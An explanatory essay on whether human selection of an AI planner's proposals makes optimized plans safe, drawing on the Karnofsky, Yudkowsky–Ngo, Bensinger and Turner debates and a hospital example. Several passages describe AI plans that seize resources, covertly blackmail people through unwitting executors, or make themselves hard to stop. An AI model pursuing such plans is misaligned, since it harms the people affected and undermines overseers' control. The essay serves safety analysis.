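# Whether a human's choice makes strongly optimized AI plans safe

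## Plans, search and the person who chooses

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems solve problems by searching. Given a goal, the system considers possible plans, predicts the result of each, and proposes those with the best predicted results. Route planners search over roads in this way, and chess programs search over moves. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now draft plans for treating patients and rewriting software.

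Since at least 2012, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued about a simple way to use such systems, in which the machine suggests plans and people decide whether to carry them out. This is appealing because a proposal on a screen does nothing by itself, and a reader who dislikes it can reject it. Critics reply that the search has already shaped the plan before anybody reads it, so any harmful steps it contains will do just as much harm when people carry them out. Both sides have used words like "safe" and "tool" loosely, and an ordinary example helps to define them.

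### A hospital network asks for a plan

Suppose a hospital network asks an AI system for a plan to halve its waiting times within a year. A *plan* is a written sequence of actions, specific enough for someone to carry out, that is meant to bring about a stated result. An example is "Open two evening clinics in March, text patients the day before to fill cancelled slots, hire four anaesthetists by June." "Become more efficient" is not a plan because it doesn't specify any actions. The *plan generator* is the AI system that searches for plans and outputs one or more. The *selector* is the person who reads the proposals and approves one or none, here perhaps the network's chief operating officer. The *executor* is whoever carries out the approved plan, here the schedulers, nurses, surgeons and possibly other software.

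The person who chooses a plan is often not the person who carries it out, and the people who carry it out may have no say. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse whose day is based on the experiences of real nurses. She spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and works the shift she had asked not to work. Nobody on the ward chose the rota, though someone presumably chose to buy the system that produced it.

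The generator needs a *score* to rank candidate plans before it shows any. For the hospital, this might be the predicted cut, in days, in the median wait between referral and first appointment. In a September 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, a fellow researcher on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky described search problems of this general kind. One function takes a candidate and gives a result, another takes the result and gives a score, and the search looks for a candidate that scores high. If *a* is the plan, *R(a)* its predicted result and *S* the scoring function, the generator searches for an *a* that makes *S(R(a))* large. The hospital's *S* depends only on the predicted cut in the median wait, so staff overtime, the budget and what happens to patients after the first appointment have no effect on the ranking.

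*Search strength* is how strongly the generator pushes its output toward high scores. The simplest measure of it is the number of candidates the generator compares. If it draws *N* plans independently from the same pool and shows the top scorer, that plan will on average beat a fraction *N*/(*N* + 1) of the pool. With ten candidates that is about 91 percent, and with ten thousand it is 99.99 percent. A weak search therefore returns what looks like an ordinary hospital plan with decent numbers, while a strong one returns an outlier. Some safety proposals deliberately limit search strength. The quantilizer, for example, picks at random among the best-scoring plans instead of taking the top one.

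An *instrumental subgoal* is an intermediate aim that helps with many different final goals. The waiting-time plan might begin by securing a larger budget, taking control of the booking system of every clinic in the region, or removing a committee that has to approve changes to the rota. Each of these would be nearly as useful if the network wanted to cut infections or save money. A *side effect* is a consequence not specified in the request. For example, the plan might halve waits by giving new patients the slots that used to go to follow-up visits, leaving people with diabetes unseen for months. Side effects can also be good, and instrumental subgoals can be harmless, as with a hospital's routine request for a bigger budget.

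### Karnofsky's tool

The classic argument for having AI only make suggestions dates from 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend the institute, a small charity that researched the dangers of advanced AI. He objected, among other things, that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an "agent" and neglected the possibility of a "tool".

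Karnofsky took Google Maps as his model. The software considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who doesn't like it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky turned this into two short programs, an agent and a tool. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then executes A. Instead of executing A, the tool reports the calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A is, which intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions would also give high values of P. In the hospital example, P is the score, A is the top-scoring plan, and the tool's report is the document the chief operating officer receives.

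Karnofsky held that a general AI running in this mode would be "far more safe" than an agent, mainly because neither of the tool's two steps is an instruction to make P large in the world. He therefore saw no reason to expect a tool to slant its report to get a plan adopted, though he allowed that it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He also addressed the worry that scoring plans requires data and that going out to collect data is already a kind of action. He thought a tool could work with the data it had and print a suggestion about what else to collect, which people could accept or refuse.

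The argument depends on what the report includes as well as on motive. A driver can see from the map that the route crosses a mountain pass in January. The chief operating officer has to learn from the report that follow-up visits are about to disappear, and if the report omits this, even innocently, it protects nobody. Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticizing, replied the same year that deciding which consequences to report is itself a hard problem.

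Armstrong made a related point in *Tools versus agents* with the request "prevent human suffering". Ideally, a tool returns two plans, kill everyone or cure every disease, and people pick the second. But Armstrong expected a superintelligent system's efficient plans to consist of steps like implementing some algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a particular politician. The reader would depend on the tool's summary to know where those steps led. This surely matters more for some plans than for others. An experienced manager can follow most of a staffing plan without help, whereas Armstrong was assuming a machine far beyond any human planner.

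Karnofsky later lost some confidence in the idea. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction might explain why so few experts worried about advanced AI, but had since concluded that no field really had the relevant expertise. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, gives two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, looked like a setting where an effective agent might be much quicker to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system arrives at its answers, which in 2012 he had guessed would generally be possible. He did not rule the approach out, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.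 The ease of building agents affects only feasibility, not the claim about safety. Opacity weakens that claim, because a person who cannot inspect the calculation has only the summary to go on when choosing a plan.

### Systems that plan and then wait

Several current systems fit neither of Karnofsky's two programs. They are agents with a stop in the middle.

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, has a plan mode. The system reads the user's files, runs commands to explore them and writes a plan. In ordinary sessions, it cannot edit the source code until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the user can approve the plan and let the system proceed under an automatic check that blocks risky actions, approve it and review every edit by hand, send it back for more work, or rewrite it in a text editor. Google added a similar read-only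 mode to its command-line assistant in March 2026. In *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*, Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) describe a system that asks questions to clarify the goal and then proposes a strategy for review. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system, the person and the agent work out an editable plan together before the agent acts.

In Claude Code and *Magentic-UI*, the person selects the plan, and the software both generates and executes it. Karnofsky's user could leave the route halfway because the user was driving, but a programmer who approves a plan and chooses the automatic check leaves the rest of the work to the software. *Magentic-UI* even lists being able to watch the agent less closely afterward as a benefit of joint planning. Since August 2026, the automatic check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions,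 so the plan, if there is one, may be the last thing a person reads before the software finishes the job.

People do seem to take the decision to approve a plan seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of requests to permit a single action. These figures don't show why users rejected the plans, though. A programmer who sends a plan back because it uses the wrong database library has made a real choice, but the revised plan may be just as dangerous.

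### Removing danger, reducing it, and answering for it

"A human makes the final decision" can support three claims: that the person's choice removes the danger, that it reduces the danger, or that it makes the person responsible for what follows. People easily confuse these claims.

Responsibility is the easiest to secure, since a rule can create it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews a patient by text and then drafts a diagnosis and a management plan. A physician edits the draft, authorizes it or asks for a follow-up consultation, and "retains accountability". The researchers ran 60 simulated cases with actors as patients. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants handled the same cases and wrote their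 own drafts for the same kind of review. The reviewers did not know who had written each draft.

In 93.3 percent of the g-AMIE cases, the reviewer's edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis, and in 21.7 percent they lowered it. The share without improvement was also high for drafts that people wrote, at 80 and 83.3 percent. Some of this is because good drafts leave little to fix, and the pattern was weaker for management plans than for diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues also warn that their setup probably understates what clinicians can do. Still, the physician was accountable in every case, including those where the edits lowered the quality of the diagnosis. Similarly, a hospital board can make a chief operating officer accountable for the waiting-time plan without making patients any safer.

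Karnofsky and his critics disagree about danger, meaning expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm weighted by how bad it would be. Human choice *reduces* danger if the plan the selector approves has lower expected harm than the generator's top plan would have had if it had gone ahead without anyone being asked. Karnofsky's "far more safe" is a comparison of this kind, so it can be true even if the selector catches only a few of the bad plans.

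Human choice *neutralizes* the danger of machine search if the approved plan is no more dangerous than one a competent person would have written for the same goal. This is a fairer standard than saying that human choice *removes* the danger. That claim is much stronger and, taken literally, can't be met, since even a plan by the best hospital manager in the country can hurt patients.

Some invented figures show how far apart these are. Out of a thousand requests, suppose the generator's top plan would cause serious harm 50 times, and selectors catch 30 of the 50. Competent planners working without the machine would have caused serious harm 5 times. Human choice has cut the danger by 60 percent, and the approved plans are still four times as dangerous as what people would have written. Now suppose a weaker search that yields only 8 harmful plans in a thousand. Selectors with the same catch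 rate let through about 3 and pass the test. Whether human choice neutralizes the danger depends on the generator as much as on the person choosing. (A selector can also pass by approving nothing, so any catch rate needs a count of the good plans that went out with the bad.)

The test works best for goals that people already plan for. If no human could write a plan for a goal, there is no human plan to compare with, and one has to ask how much danger people would accept to reach the goal.

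One medical study comes close to a direct measurement. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE, the system on which g-AMIE builds, before an urgent care visit. AMIE drafted a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Physicians then rated AMIE's plans and the doctors' plans without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in safety (p = 1.0) or appropriateness (p = 0.1), but rated the doctors' plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

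AMIE's plans appeared about as safe as a competent doctor's even though no person selected among them, which would leave no danger for human choice to remove. But a hundred patients are too few to reveal a rare disaster, and the practice had already screened out emergencies. Nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so the raters judged them only on paper. The doctors also had AMIE's transcript and list of possible diagnoses before the visit, so the human benchmark was partly AMIE's own work. And AMIE drew up its plans from a conversation, which is very different from comparing ten thousand candidates and keeping the top scorer.

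## The argument that a plan is dangerous whoever carries it out

The argument against relying on human choice has five premises:

1. Hard goals need strong search.
2. Most plans that reach hard goals contain harmful instrumental subgoals or harmful side effects.
3. This is a fact about the world and the plans, not about the planner's motives.
4. Passing a plan through human hands does not change what it does.
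5. People cannot reliably tell the harmful plans from the others.

The conclusion is that human choice does not eliminate the danger. Someone who accepts all five premises can still believe that human choice reduces it, perhaps by a lot.

Premise 3 addresses the view of people like Karnofsky, who saw no reason for a tool to slant its report. If the harm comes from the plans themselves, even an honest tool can produce a harmful one. Premises 4 and 5 cover two ways people might prevent that harm. The person carrying out a harmful plan might not follow it as written, and the person choosing among plans might reject it.

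Most of these ideas come up in Yudkowsky's September 2021 conversation with Ngo, though nobody there arranged them this way. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in it his "main" argument. He was answering Ngo's questions, and someone else's questions would have led to different answers.

### Ngo's planner and Yudkowsky's time machine

Ngo started from the visual cortex, which can recognize a mouse without searching for ways to catch one. He wondered whether a planning system could also lack goals, and proposed one that makes much better plans than any human but "just writes them down for humans to look at".

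Yudkowsky had already introduced a thought experiment that bears on this. It uses a standard example in the field, the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only aim is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky suggested picturing it as a malfunctioning time machine that has no mind and emits whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. If the output that leads to the most paperclips is a design for microscopic machines that kill the programmers, the time machine emits that design. He got the idea from writing a story, never published, in which time travel had to leave history consistent. In the story, the time loop killed the people who built the machine, because they would have shut it down if they had lived.

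When Ngo proposed a system that only writes plans down, Yudkowsky asked what would make it safer than the time machine if it could do the same things. He also asked what criterion it would use to choose the plans people see. Suppose an AI designs microscopic machines, and the first step in building them is to make some DNA. The AI could send the sequences straight to a laboratory, or people could read them off a screen and retype them into an email. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety, and asked why it should matter that the output passed through "the causal systems called humans".

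Ngo guessed that part of the problem is that a system trained on feedback about its plans may learn to make plans that get good feedback instead of good plans. Yudkowsky replied that the problem remains even if the system does exactly what its builders asked, because it still outputs plans that lead, when people follow them, to results that score high. He said that asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for "nonwet water", because the work itself is consequentialist, rather than the system that does it. "Consequentialist" here means selecting things for their predicted consequences, and doesn't refer to the ethical theory.

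He did make one concession. Nate Soares, who was moderating, pointed out that some listeners would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous version. In other words, someone could turn one into the other by typing a single instruction. (They were discussing a planner built for hypothetical problems and then given a real one.)

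The time machine supports premise 3 better than premise 4. It shows that harmful output doesn't require a harmful motive, but it selects its output partly by what people will do with it. If it printed a plan to halve a hospital's waiting times, the chief operating officer would sign that plan and the staff would finish it, because the machine wouldn't print a plan that failed to halve them. Human refusal could therefore never stop it. An ordinary generator might instead rank plans by the results they would have *if* people carried them out, and people would reject some of the plans it ranked highest. Yudkowsky himself said that a superintelligence would be weaker than the machine, which could pick winning tickets in a truly random lottery.

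### Which goals are hard enough?

Yudkowsky joked that he could write a program that very safely outputs a high-level plan for saving the world by printing a message that tells Ngo to save it. His point was that the danger comes from how hard the system has to work to find the plan, and this program leaves all of that work to Ngo.

Yudkowsky had extreme goals in mind. In Scott Alexander's account of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky starts by assuming that whoever first builds powerful AI must use it for some feat that stops others from destroying the world with theirs. Premise 1 may not apply to a far less extreme goal, such as halving a hospital's waiting times.

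*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalized dialogue between its author and John Wentworth, applies the reasoning to curing cancer. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for a cure, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nobody has yet chosen a plan or acted on one, but he already expects most of the plans that might work to involve acquiring resources, usually in ways unfriendly to human values. Human values are complicated, so a plan that respects them has to meet many more conditions than one that only has to work.

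In the comments, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, yet it clearly fails for chess, since people have built programs that beat grandmasters and do nothing else. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it holds for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer belongs with the dangerous goals. Another commenter suggested that a safe system can probably do a task that is easy or well isolated from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at one ten times higher.

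In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's AI system. Many mathematicians had considered the hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the points at which a certain function equals zero, the most important open problem in their field. As Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

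This supports Ngo's guess that a very hard problem need not have a dangerous solution. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had similarly thought that a system might prove another famous problem, the ABC conjecture, with a huge memory and a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But it shows that difficulty alone is a poor guide to danger. A proof only has to satisfy a checker, unlike a hospital plan, which has to work on staff, patients and budgets.

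Unexpected results in mathematics tend to be harmless. Anthropic says Claude once failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but found a different result, an "unintended byproduct" of the request. In a hospital, though, the equivalent might be that a patient with diabetes loses an appointment.

The proof also suggests a way around premise 5. Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, but it passed 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Yet mathematicians know the result is true, because they can check the proof without understanding it. In 2021, Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would consider science riskier to hand over to AI than theorem-proving partly because people have to read and judge the results. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. No program can check a hospital plan the way Lean checks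 a proof, so its reviewers have to rely on reading and judgment, as the doctors who edited g-AMIE's drafts did.

How much the rarity of good plans matters depends on premise 5. One commenter on the Wentworth dialogue argued that rarity is not a serious obstacle, because if people can recognize a good plan, they can train an AI on their judgments until it finds more. Another replied that judging a single plan might take ten hours, so if only one in a hundred million is good, finding it by reading would take more than 100,000 years. The first answered that people can also learn from bad plans by saying which of two is better. That seems right for plans that are bad in visible ways, but comparing plans doesn't help if the person judging them prefers the one whose harm is better hidden.

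### Does the danger come from the plans or the planner?

Premise 3 resembles a better-known idea, instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of many different goals to call for the same intermediate steps. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares this to driving: people have many destinations, but almost everyone has to stop for fuel sometimes. The worry there is about an AI that has strange goals and is indifferent to people rather than malicious. Premises 2 and 3 instead hold one goal fixed and make a claim about most of the *plans* that reach it.

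Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on instrumental convergence, draws this distinction in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He calls the claim about plans "success-conditioned convergence", and one example is Rob Bensinger's claim that a randomly sampled plan for a sufficiently ambitious technology would very probably kill everyone. Turner objects that we can't infer anything about the plan on the screen from a fact about most plans until someone specifies how the system picks it. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

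Turner does think that the world determines how much a planner's chance of success falls when it must also be safe. He measures this drop as an *alignment tax*. If *p(a)* is the probability that plan *a* succeeds, the tax is the highest *p(a)* among all plans minus the highest *p(a)* among safe ones.

Suppose the hospital's best plan has a 90 percent chance of halving waiting times but abolishes the committee that checks new rotas for safety. The best plan that keeps the committee has an 84 percent chance. The tax is six percentage points, whatever system does the planning. But a generator that ranks plans only by their chance of success will propose abolishing the committee, while one that excludes unsafe plans will not.

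At one extreme, no safe plan exists. Turner's example is the goal of torturing everyone forever, where the danger comes from the task itself. At the other extreme, the tax is zero, and any danger comes from how the generator chooses plans.

A commenter replied that the space of plans could still be the right first explanation of the danger. Suppose two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door. Someone who closes the door will almost never trap more than 55 percent of the particles on the left, because very few arrangements of the gas look like that. Even with 10,000 particles, the chance is below one in 10²³. In principle, a device could do it by tracking the particles and opening and shutting the door at the right moments. But the rarity of such arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person with an ordinary door almost never does.

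The commenter left open whether AI resembles the person at the door or the device, which is the real disagreement. A generator that samples blindly and keeps whatever succeeds resembles the person. One that has learned from millions of human plans might not, since it starts from plans that people were willing to write. Premise 3 is therefore too strong, but a weaker version still holds: if the score counts only success, and success is easier without safety, the generator will tend to propose harmful plans even without a harmful motive. Turner himself calls a version of this a valid conjecture.

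That version still gives a hospital reason to worry. A chief operating officer who sees both plans can accept the six-point loss to keep the committee, but one who sees only the top plan may not know that this option exists.

### What people change by carrying out a plan

Premise 4 is convincing in Yudkowsky's DNA example because people take only one step, copying a sequence they can't interpret, and the laboratory does the rest. The hospital plan would take a year and involve hundreds of people, who would have many more chances to change the outcome.

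The people who carry out a plan may know things that its generator doesn't. A scheduler might know that the empty Tuesday slots in the booking data are for people with infected wounds who turn up without an appointment, so an instruction to fill them would look wrong at once. Staff can also refuse. A nurse who considers a new rota unsafe might not work it, though the fictional nurse in Wells and Park's article gave in. Managers who would willingly move appointments might balk at breaking into another clinic's computers, partly because they could go to prison. The law is less likely to prevent the loss of follow-up visits, since rescheduling them may be legal.

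Delay helps when harm shows up early. If follow-up visits drop sharply in April, someone who counts them can halt the plan in May. There is no such opportunity once a pathogen has left the laboratory. Delay also makes a plan's predictions outdated, which may spoil its useful parts as easily as its harmful ones.

People's aims shift during long projects, too. Another commenter on the Wentworth dialogue observed that someone cleaning a kitchen for five minutes has one aim throughout. Someone looking for a new job, though, may want something different by the time the search ends. Similarly, a hospital that set out to cut waiting times might decide halfway through that keeping staff matters more, regardless of the written plan.

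Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and at each step there is a 5 percent chance that someone notices the problem and stops it. If those chances are independent, the plan reaches the end about 36 percent of the time. With only one step, as in the DNA example, it reaches the end 95 percent of the time. Human execution can therefore make a plan much less dangerous even when no individual is especially watchful.

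But the calculation assumes that each step gives somebody a fair chance to notice the danger, and a commenter on the Wentworth dialogue described a case where it doesn't. An AI asked for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster tells the player to ask the grandmaster how the trip to Madrid went, then come back for further instructions. The grandmaster realizes that the AI knows about an affair and will reveal it if the player loses, and so throws the game. The player has delivered a threat without knowing it, and adding more such steps, or giving each one to a different person, would not make anyone more likely to notice.

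Incomplete execution can even do harm that the full plan would not. Suppose the plan gives follow-up slots to new patients in March and opens evening clinics for the follow-up patients in June. If the money runs out in May, the follow-up patients lose their slots and never get the evening clinics.

Stopping a plan can be hard as well. In his notes on the 2021 conversation, Soares compared a plan that works in many circumstances to a laser that stays on target through fog and mirrors. People who try to halt or redirect such a plan are another obstacle like the fog. Although a written plan can't react when someone abandons it, its early steps can make it hard to stop. The hospital plan might begin with a five-year contract that carries a large cancellation fee, or with the dismissal of everyone who knows how to run the old booking system. Abandoned plans don't succeed, so a generator that accounts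 for the chance of people giving up is more likely to produce plans like these.

So premise 4 is false as a general claim. It holds best for plans whose harm comes from a few steps that the executor can't interpret or can't undo. Shah, who later joined the discussion with Yudkowsky, argued that an AI would have to be more intelligent for its plans to cause extinction if people carried them out.

### Who ends up with the money?

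Premise 2 covers both harmful side effects and harmful instrumental subgoals, and having a human carry out the plan affects the two differently. A side effect like cancelling follow-up visits harms patients in the same way whether a person or a program does it. But for subgoals such as gaining money or control, it matters a great deal who acts.

Suppose the hospital plan calls for a larger budget and control of the booking system of every clinic in the region. An AI agent that carried out the plan using its own accounts would hold both. It could use them for other purposes and might become harder to shut down, which is why people worry about AI systems that gather resources. If hospital staff carry out the plan, the hospital holds the money and the passwords, and the generator gains nothing it can use by itself. The hospital can spend the money on something else next year or give the clinics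 their systems back.

So a resource-gathering step isn't the same threat in human hands, but it can still threaten other people. The smaller clinics have lost control of their bookings, and their patients may have nowhere else to go. A ruthless human manager might have proposed the same thing, but a stronger search could find more effective ways to do it. In the same notes, Soares imagined a plan for a technology company that would succeed almost every time, whoever wrote it, perhaps by analyzing competitors' psychological weak points with superhuman skill. Competitors would have good reason to fear the plan even though the founder would keep the money.

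Leaving people in charge is even less reassuring on a larger scale. Ngo's list of goals included taking over the United States. A plan that put a dozen people in control of the country would leave humans with all the power but would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone else.

People can also formally own a system without controlling it in practice. Suppose the hospital asks the generator every week how to run the region's bookings, and the staff always approve its answer because they no longer understand the system well enough to do anything else. They still hold the passwords, but the generator now has a large influence over the region's clinics, and the hospital would struggle to run them without it.

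### Steps that create new autonomous systems

Unlike hiring four anaesthetists, installing an AI agent that rebooks patients without asking anybody means people are no longer in charge of what happens next, even if a person signs the purchase order. The schedulers who knew about the Tuesday slots may never see the agent's decisions, and its mistakes can reach thousands of patients before the next staff meeting. If the plan also gives the agent a budget, the agent controls resources that people would otherwise hold.

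Soares argued in the comments on the Wentworth dialogue that plans for hard goals will often contain a step such as "do some experiments, think about the results and decide what to do next". The world is too unpredictable for a plan to list every contingency, and a plan with only 30 yes-or-no turning points already has more than a billion branches. The single step is much shorter, but something has to do the thinking, which Soares called a *reasoner*. In his view, an AI that only gives advice on such goals will either fail to produce a plan, produce one that runs a reasoner, or need people to return with new observations and ask for each next move. People would have to make the reasoner safe in the second case and the adviser safe in the third. He allowed that some goals might not need a reasoner, perhaps even a cancer cure, if enough fast trial and error would achieve them.

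But a reasoner can also be a person. The hospital plan might have a ward manager check the figures every Friday and decide whether to keep the evening clinics open. For goals that people can manage, this provides the reasoning the plan needs without creating a new autonomous system, and the manager can notice that patients have gone missing. It works less well if the plan needs decisions every second, or an understanding that no human has. People would most want a machine's help with goals like these, and would also be most likely to approve a plan that puts another machine in charge of them.

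## Whether most plans for hard goals contain harmful steps

Nobody can check by counting whether most plans for hard goals contain harmful steps (premise 2), because almost all of those plans will never be written down. People have defended the premise with thought experiments and, less directly, with theorems.

### Bensinger's random plan

The most explicit thought experiment comes from *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had a different name when Karnofsky criticized it in 2012. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some existing formal language, with the odds weighted by length, presumably so that short plans come up more often than long ones. The only other thing we know about the plan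 is that it would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). Bensinger claims that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

He gives three reasons. First, emulating a brain is so hard that a successful plan usually requires acquiring a lot of knowledge and technology along the way, enough to do many other dangerous things. Second, plans are more likely to succeed if they include gathering resources and removing threats. Third, people are both a source of resources and a threat. Our bodies, food, water and sunlight could be used for something else in the plan, and we might build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.

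The point about dangerous knowledge shows only that the plan *could* do harm. Patients can be safe in a hospital whose pharmacy holds enough morphine to kill them all. Most of the argument therefore depends on resources and threats, but that part has a gap. Bensinger draws from plans that are already certain to succeed, so an extra step can't make them more likely to succeed. He needs the separate claim that most successful plans are ruthless.

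One reader of the post suggested that ruthless plans could outnumber gentle ones among the plans that succeed, which might close the gap. A plan that overwhelms all opposition has many slight variations that also work, whereas a gentler plan may fail if one detail changes. But the reader doubted that this was enough, because a complete plan for taking over the world might be much longer than a modest plan for emulating a brain. Giving shorter plans more weight would then favor the modest one. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

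Bensinger was also arguing for something much stronger than premise 2. In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he explains that many goals must call for similar steps, and that those steps must also be ones that would kill everybody, given the opportunity. Premise 2 requires only that the steps be harmful. In the hospital example, a plan that halves waiting times by dropping follow-up visits harms patients, so premise 2 could be true of many goals even if Bensinger is wrong about random plans.

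### The cost of specifying a friendly plan

Raymond Arnold's dialogue with John Wentworth, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, uses the list of possible cancer cures to reach a similar conclusion in terms of information. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a condition that rules out half of the remaining plans adds one bit to a plan's specification. Wentworth thinks that a resource-gathering plan takes few bits to specify, and that one people would accept takes many more. If acceptability took 30 extra bits, only about one resource-gathering plan in a billion would be acceptable. Wentworth suspected that many people instead imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

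The number of bits matters a great deal, and there is reason to think it is smaller for ordinary goals. A plan to hire four anaesthetists by June acquires resources, but it can be harmless without encoding all of human ethics, because it leaves nearly everything people care about as it was. The complexity of human values becomes a serious problem when a plan remakes a large part of the world, since it then has to get many things right that a smaller plan would not affect.

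A commenter on the dialogue asked whether it is easier to solve a problem directly, with existing resources and methods known to be safe, or to seek power first. The direct way is easier when existing resources are enough, which the commenter thought would rarely be true of anything really worth doing. But a hospital network already has buildings, staff and a budget, and it may well be able to halve its waiting times with them.

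The count also depends on the language. In a formal language with no words for people, "without hurting any patients" would need long definitions of patients and of hurting. In English it takes four words, because the reader already knows what they mean. A plan generator that learned English from human writing can also supply much of that meaning.

### Ten plans and two answers

Any statement about "most plans" needs a measure, which is a rule for how much each plan counts. Suppose exactly ten plans would halve the hospital's waiting times. Seven involve taking control of the booking system of every clinic in the region, and three involve getting the clinics to cooperate. Each takeover plan fits on one page, while each cooperative plan takes two because negotiation requires more steps.

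One way to weight the plans is by length, with each page halving a plan's weight. Another is by how often hospital managers would write them. Suppose that in 100 plans written by managers, each takeover plan appears once and each cooperative plan 31 times.

| Measure | Takeover plans | Cooperative plans | Share that take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 × 1/2 = 3.5 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | 82% |
| How often managers write them | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 31 = 93 | 7% |

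Both rows contain the same plans, which would affect the clinics in the same way. Turner's objection in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* applies to both rows, because any weighting of plans already assumes something about how an AI selects them.

But the world still matters. Let *h* be the share of harmful plans among everything the generator might produce, before anyone knows which plans work. Let *s*₁ be the share of harmful plans that succeed, and *s*₂ the share of harmless plans that succeed. If we throw away the failures, the odds that a remaining plan is harmful are

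*h*/(1 − *h*) × *s*₁/*s*₂.

The generator determines *h*, while *s*₁/*s*₂ depends largely on the world. Suppose one plan in a thousand is harmful. If the goal is to halve waiting times, perhaps 60 percent of harmful plans and 30 percent of harmless ones would work, so about one in 500 successful plans is harmful. For a much harder goal, harmful plans might succeed once in a thousand tries and harmless ones once in a million. With the same generator, about half of the successful plans would then be harmful.

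Premise 2 can therefore be false for ordinary goals and true for extreme ones. The main question is whether ruthlessness gives a plan a bigger advantage as goals get harder. It may for goals that other people would resist, such as taking over the galaxy, the last item on Ngo's list. It doesn't for chess, at least if the plan consists only of chess moves.

### Generators that learned from human text

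Bensinger knew that real systems don't choose plans at random. He argued that current machine learning is on track to produce something more like his random plans than like the plans of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he conceded in a footnote that neither picture is a particularly good approximation. His point was that we feel comfortable with most plans because they are weak or because human brains produced them, and that AI systems lack the psychology humans share and won't stay weak.

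Readers of the post objected that anyone can describe any planning process as random sampling with some weighting, so the description tells us nothing until someone says what the weighting is and how it differs from a person's. They also argued that a system trained on human writing picks up human habits of thought, at least to some extent. One reader pointed out that if a system is good at predicting people, a user can ask it what plan a person would write, rather than what would work, and follow that plan. Showing that this is dangerous would require showing that the plans people write are dangerous.

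Bensinger had already answered part of this in his post. He wrote that a system doesn't need to be human to model humans, just as it doesn't need to be a cloud to model clouds. He expects most systems that imitate people well to be complicated and alien inside.

That may be right, but it concerns how the system works internally. A good weather model predicts rain accurately even though it works nothing like a cloud. If a generator's plans matched those of hospital managers, they would include harmful steps about as often as the managers' plans do, however strange the calculation that produced them.

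Bensinger's answer is stronger when the goal is beyond anything people have achieved. No person has written a working plan for whole-brain emulation, so a faithful imitator would produce one that fails. To produce a successful plan, a system would need something other than imitation. (Bensinger wasn't sure that systems like GPT could ever produce one.) After training models to imitate people, developers also reward them for success, which makes plans that work more common, whether or not people would have written them. Keeping a generator close to human plans is a separate problem.

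The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by giving every living person tumors, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) tried a version of this example on GPT-4o, by then an old model. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumors, it refused on moral grounds.

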